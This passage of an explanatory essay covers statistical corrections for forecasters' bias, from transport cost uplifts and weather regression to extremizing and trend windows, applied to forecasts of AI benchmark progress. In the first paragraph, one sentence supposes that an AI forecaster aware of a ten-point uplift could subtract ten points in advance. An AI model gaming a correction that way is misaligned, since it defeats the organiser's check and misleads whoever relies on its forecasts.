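The rule can also change people's behaviour. Flyvbjerg warns that contractors may spend a reserve because it is there. By 2011 ministers worried that the uplifts were pushing up costs, according to TransportXtra's *Treasury rethinks optimism bias amid fears it fuels cost increases* (2011). Under HM Treasury's current rules, *The Green Book 2026* (2026), departments should base uplifts on their own past forecast errors and typically should not hand the reserve to the project. Park mentions the risk that planners who expect an uplift will submit lower estimates. An AI forecaster who knew that the organiser would add ten points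 to every answer could likewise subtract ten points first.

*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles and found mostly favourable evidence for the method, provided the past projects resembled the new one. Iceland's road agency had little to gain from it because its forecasts were already accurate. In a study of 57 hydroelectric dams, the method would have stopped some bad projects but also some good ones. A correction helps only if the bias exists and continues, and AI forecasters have less evidence of that than railway planners do.

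### Weather forecasts and daily feedback

Weather services have far more evidence about their errors. In January 1972, a statistical forecast of the chance of rain replaced one that forecasters in the United States had made by judgment, according to *MOS from 1972 to 2012* (Dallavalle, 2020). The method, Model Output Statistics, fits a statistical relationship between a computer model's forecasts of the atmosphere and the weather that followed. Harry Glahn and Dale Lowry set it out in a paper that December, and course notes from the University of Maryland describe it as essentially multiple linear regression.

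Here is an invented example. When the model forecasts a high of 20°C for a town in a valley, the average high turns out to be 17°C, and when it forecasts 30°C, the average is 29°C. The line through these points is:

corrected temperature = 1.2 × model's temperature − 7

For a forecast of 25°C, the correction gives 23°C. Subtracting two degrees from every forecast would be wrong on both cool and hot days, whereas the regression corrects both the level and the slope. According to NOAA's *What is MOS?*, forecasters now also feed recent observations and facts about the location and climate into the regression.

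Daily feedback makes such corrections reliable in weather forecasting. Suppose a model's lasting bias varies from town to town with a standard deviation *s* of 2 degrees, and a single day's error varies around that bias with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. After *n* independent days, the average error measures the bias with an uncertainty *e* of 3/√n. The share of the measured bias to remove is s² / (s² + e²), which is 31% after one day and 98% after 90 days. Neighbouring days are not fully independent, so a real forecaster would need longer, but a few seasons of data are plenty. If the weather service changes its model, the old correction stops being valid because the new model has different biases, but the service can run the new model on old days and estimate the correction again. AI forecasters get only a few effectively independent results a year, and they can't rerun 2022 with a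 different set of forecasters.

### Energy costs and solar power

Trend extrapolation needs only past data on the quantity being forecast, not a record of the forecasters' errors. In 2021 Jing Meng and colleagues compared it with expert judgment for six energy technologies, including solar panels and nuclear power. They collected experts' earlier forecasts, calculated what simple formulas would have predicted from the data available at the time, and checked both against 2019 costs.

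One kind of formula assumes that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Another, Wright's law, assumes that it falls by a constant percentage each time total production doubles. If the fall is 20% per doubling, three doublings bring the cost to 0.8³, or 51%, of its starting value. The formulas did better overall than the experts, whose ranges were narrower and missed the true cost more often. But nearly all the forecasts, including those from formulas, underestimated progress in almost every technology.

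The best-known low forecasts of an energy technology are those of the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments. In 2010, when the world had about 40 gigawatts of solar power, the IEA's main scenario put the total at about 180 gigawatts in 2024. The world reached that in early 2015. The scenario implied that capacity would double every six and a half years, although it had been doubling about every two. In later reports, the IEA started from the new, higher capacity but again wrongly assumed that yearly installations would level off. The IEA presents its figures as consequences of stated policies, but many readers used them as forecasts.

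Following the trend isn't always right for new technologies. Participants in the 2022 persuasion tournament expected far too much progress in green hydrogen and carbon removal, and a forecaster who had applied solar power's rate of improvement to either would also have done badly.

### Making a crowd's forecast more extreme

Averaging many people's probabilities often gives a number that is too close to 50%. In 2014 Jonathan Baron and colleagues at the Good Judgment Project gave two reasons for this. Random errors near the ends of the scale pull the average towards the middle, because someone who should say 98% can be far too low but only slightly too high. And people who each hold part of the evidence are right to be cautious, even though together they know enough to be confident.

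Suppose five people start at 50% and each sees a different, independent piece of evidence that doubles the odds. Each then says 67%, and so does their average. All the evidence together multiplies the odds by 32, which makes the correct probability 97%.

The correction, called extremizing, pushes the average *p* away from 50%:

corrected probability = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

This correction multiplies the log odds of the average forecast by *a*. If *a* is 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%. In the example of the five people, the right value of *a* is 5, but if all five had seen the same piece of evidence, it would be 1, which means no correction. Organisers estimate *a* from questions with known answers. Also in 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues averaged the log odds instead of the probabilities before applying the correction. On forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people,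 their method beat several standard ways of combining forecasts.

Extremizing would mostly have made AI forecasts worse. With *a* at 2, the superforecasters' 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold becomes 0.06%, and the LEAP experts' 10% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium problem by 2027 becomes 1.2%. Both events happened. The AI Digest respondents gave chances of 60%, 65% and 30% that OpenAI would raise three of its risk ratings, and it raised all three. Extremizing changes these forecasts to 69%, 78% and 16%, which worsens the Brier score from 0.26 to 0.29 because the third forecast worsens by more than the other two combined improve.

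The method assumes that a crowd's forecast is on the right side of 50% but too close to it. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters probably all knew much the same facts, and their forecast was on the wrong side. An exponent of one half, which moves forecasts towards 50%, would have raised it from 2.3% to 13%, but nobody had a reason to choose that exponent in 2022.

### The capabilities index

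The Forecasting Research Institute found that the persuasion tournament's forecasters did not clearly beat trend extrapolation, but that result covers all subjects, not just AI. A cleaner case for AI is Cotra's January 2026 forecast on Planned Obsolescence. It extended the recent trend of 15.5 points a year to predict that the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of the year.

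Epoch AI reported in its newsletter of 11 November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, beating the record of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The index had therefore risen by 20 points instead of the forecast 15, and the 5-point miss is about four months of progress at the old rate. Part of the miss comes from the starting date. Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154, in November 2025, and counting from then puts the trend at 171 for the end of 2026.

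Epoch AI can add benchmarks to the index, which could shift its scale, but there is no sign of a large shift. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the index had risen by an average of about 14 points a year since September 2024, close to Cotra's figure. So the trend forecast was too low, but it predicted about three quarters of the rise, which is better than most 2026 benchmark forecasts by people.

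### A fixed correction for the 2025 benchmarks

A correction for past misses might have done better. At the start of 2025, an organiser could have corrected the AI Digest median forecasts using the first round of Steinhardt's contest, where forecasters were 38 points too low on MATH and 10 too low on MMLU, an average of 24 points.

The simplest correction adds 24 points to every forecast. Another multiplies the expected rise on the log-odds scale. On that scale, MATH and MMLU scores together rose three times as much as forecast in 2022, which gives a multiplier of 3. If the organiser sets MATH aside as a fluke, the multiplier falls to 1.8, based on MMLU alone.

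| Benchmark | Median forecast | Plus 24 points | Rise × 3 | Rise × 1.8 | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 64% | 75% | 55% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 112% | 98% | 94% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 84% | 97% | 84% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 62% | 86% | 94% | 80% | 82% |
| Average miss | 10 points | 17 points | 22 points | 10 points | |

All three corrections overshoot on FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld. Only the Cybench forecast clearly improves. The mildest correction leaves the average miss at 10 points but shifts the forecasts from slightly too low overall to too high. On the log-odds scale, it increases the average miss from 0.54 to 0.69. It would also have raised the RE-Bench forecast from 1.1 to about 1.5, when the result was 1.13.

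Even an organiser who knew the answers couldn't have done much better with a single correction factor. Multiplying every forecast rise by 1.24 would have made the total rise correct, but the average miss would still have been 8 points, because some forecasts were too high and others too low. As with the British transport projects, removing the average bias leaves most of the individual errors.

The people who expected faster progress than the median also had mixed results. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, its staff did particularly well on Cybench compared with other respondents. Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413 but did worst on SWE-bench Verified, where he expected too much progress. Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen also expected too much progress on RE-Bench.

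The weather formula shows that the organiser had little evidence to base a correction on. Errors on individual benchmarks in 2025 had a standard deviation of about 0.6, measured as the natural logarithm of the actual rise divided by the forecast rise. Two benchmarks with errors correlated at 0.5 are worth about 1.3 independent ones, so *e* is about 0.5. If lasting biases also have a standard deviation of 0.5, which is a guess, the organiser should apply only about half of the measured correction. That cuts the factor from 3 to about 1.7, which is close to the table's mildest correction but still too large.

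The correction looks better for revenue. The AI Digest respondents expected the three companies' revenue to grow 3.4-fold in 2025, and it grew 6.5-fold from the baseline printed in the survey. Correcting Cotra's forecast of $110 billion for December 2026 for the same error, on a logarithmic scale, would have raised it to about $215 billion. If the organiser first replaced the out-of-date baseline with $6.4 billion, the corrected forecast would be about $156 billion. The year isn't over, but OpenAI and Anthropic alone passed $100 billion by July, so some upward correction was probably right. Its size depends heavily on whether the organiser noticed that the previous year's baseline was out of date.

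### Saturation, breaks in trend and the choice of window

The 112% in the table is an extreme case of saturation. Working in log odds keeps every forecast below 100%, but it doesn't account for a benchmark's real ceiling, which may be lower. If between 5% and 10% of a benchmark's questions are faulty, scores may stop somewhere between 90% and 95%. The two log-odds corrections put SWE-bench Verified at 94% and 98%, so both could be too high.

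Forecasters can also overestimate how much progress will slow as scores approach a benchmark's maximum. Cotra calculated that a capabilities index of 169 corresponded to about 85% on FrontierMath, then lowered the estimate to about 80% because progress would probably slow near the top. By September 2026 the best score was 94%.

Breaks in a trend are a bigger problem, because a rule fitted to the past cannot predict them. Correcting the 2023 MATH forecasts by the full miss of 2022 would have badly overshot. The forecasters can also change. Hypermind's entrants in 2021 had seen little progress on MATH, whereas half of AI Digest's respondents expected human-level machines by 2030. One group's past forecasts are a doubtful reference class for another's, just as cost overruns on railways would be a poor guide to those on roads. Flyvbjerg acknowledges that the method may fail to predict outcomes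 without historical precedent, and that suitable comparisons are harder to find for unfamiliar technology.

Another choice is the window, or how many years of data to fit the trend to. METR's January 2026 announcement gave three doubling times for the 50% time horizon, each measured over a different window. The table extends each trend from Claude Opus 4.5's 5 hours in November 2025 to 20 November 2026, the date of METR's update.

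| Data since | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 18 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 34 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 83 hours |

The November result was roughly 40 hours. Forecasts based on one announcement ranged from less than half that to twice that, and the window in the middle came closest.

A short window picks up a change in the growth rate sooner, but it measures the rate less precisely. Suppose there is one reading every three months, each with an error of 0.6 doublings. The standard error of the estimated growth rate is then about 0.76 doublings a year with one year of data and about 0.05 with seven. If the past year's growth was 3.4 doublings, the 95% range is roughly 1.9 to 4.9, so a 5-hour horizon would grow to roughly 19 to 150 hours in a year. The seven-year estimate is about 14 times more precise, but it measures an average that may no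 longer apply.

Averaging the three forecasts on a logarithmic scale gives 37 hours, close to the November result. One success can't show that averaging windows is a good rule, but averaging does spare the forecaster from choosing a window, and it is easy to choose one that gives a preferred answer.

### Do language models make the same error?

A language model could replace the human forecaster. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on questions about future events, so the answers could not have been in the training data. Members of the public and superforecasters also answered 200 of the questions. The best models did about as well as the public's median forecast and significantly worse than the superforecasters' median.

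Those models are now old. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, reported in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that superforecasters still led the overall ranking that year. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark's human baseline by 2028, and the median expert expected it by 2030. Some superforecasters thought an early win for AI would mean little, because the baseline dates from 2024 and many questions concern weather, sport or finance, where access to data matters more than judgment.

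These comparisons pool questions on many subjects, so they don't show whether language models forecast AI progress too low. There is reason to expect low forecasts from models that work from memory, because their knowledge stops at a certain date. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a model whose information is eight months old starts from a quarter of the current figure. A web search would fix this, and so would a rule that adds the missing growth, since the developer knows when the model's training data ends.

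The weather services' method would also suit language models better than people. Karger and colleagues publish 1,000 questions every two weeks, some of which resolve within seven days. A model can answer all of them, so an organiser could measure its biases from thousands of forecasts. To correct its forecasts of AI progress, though, the organiser would need many more questions about AI, and the answers would still depend on the same few AI releases.
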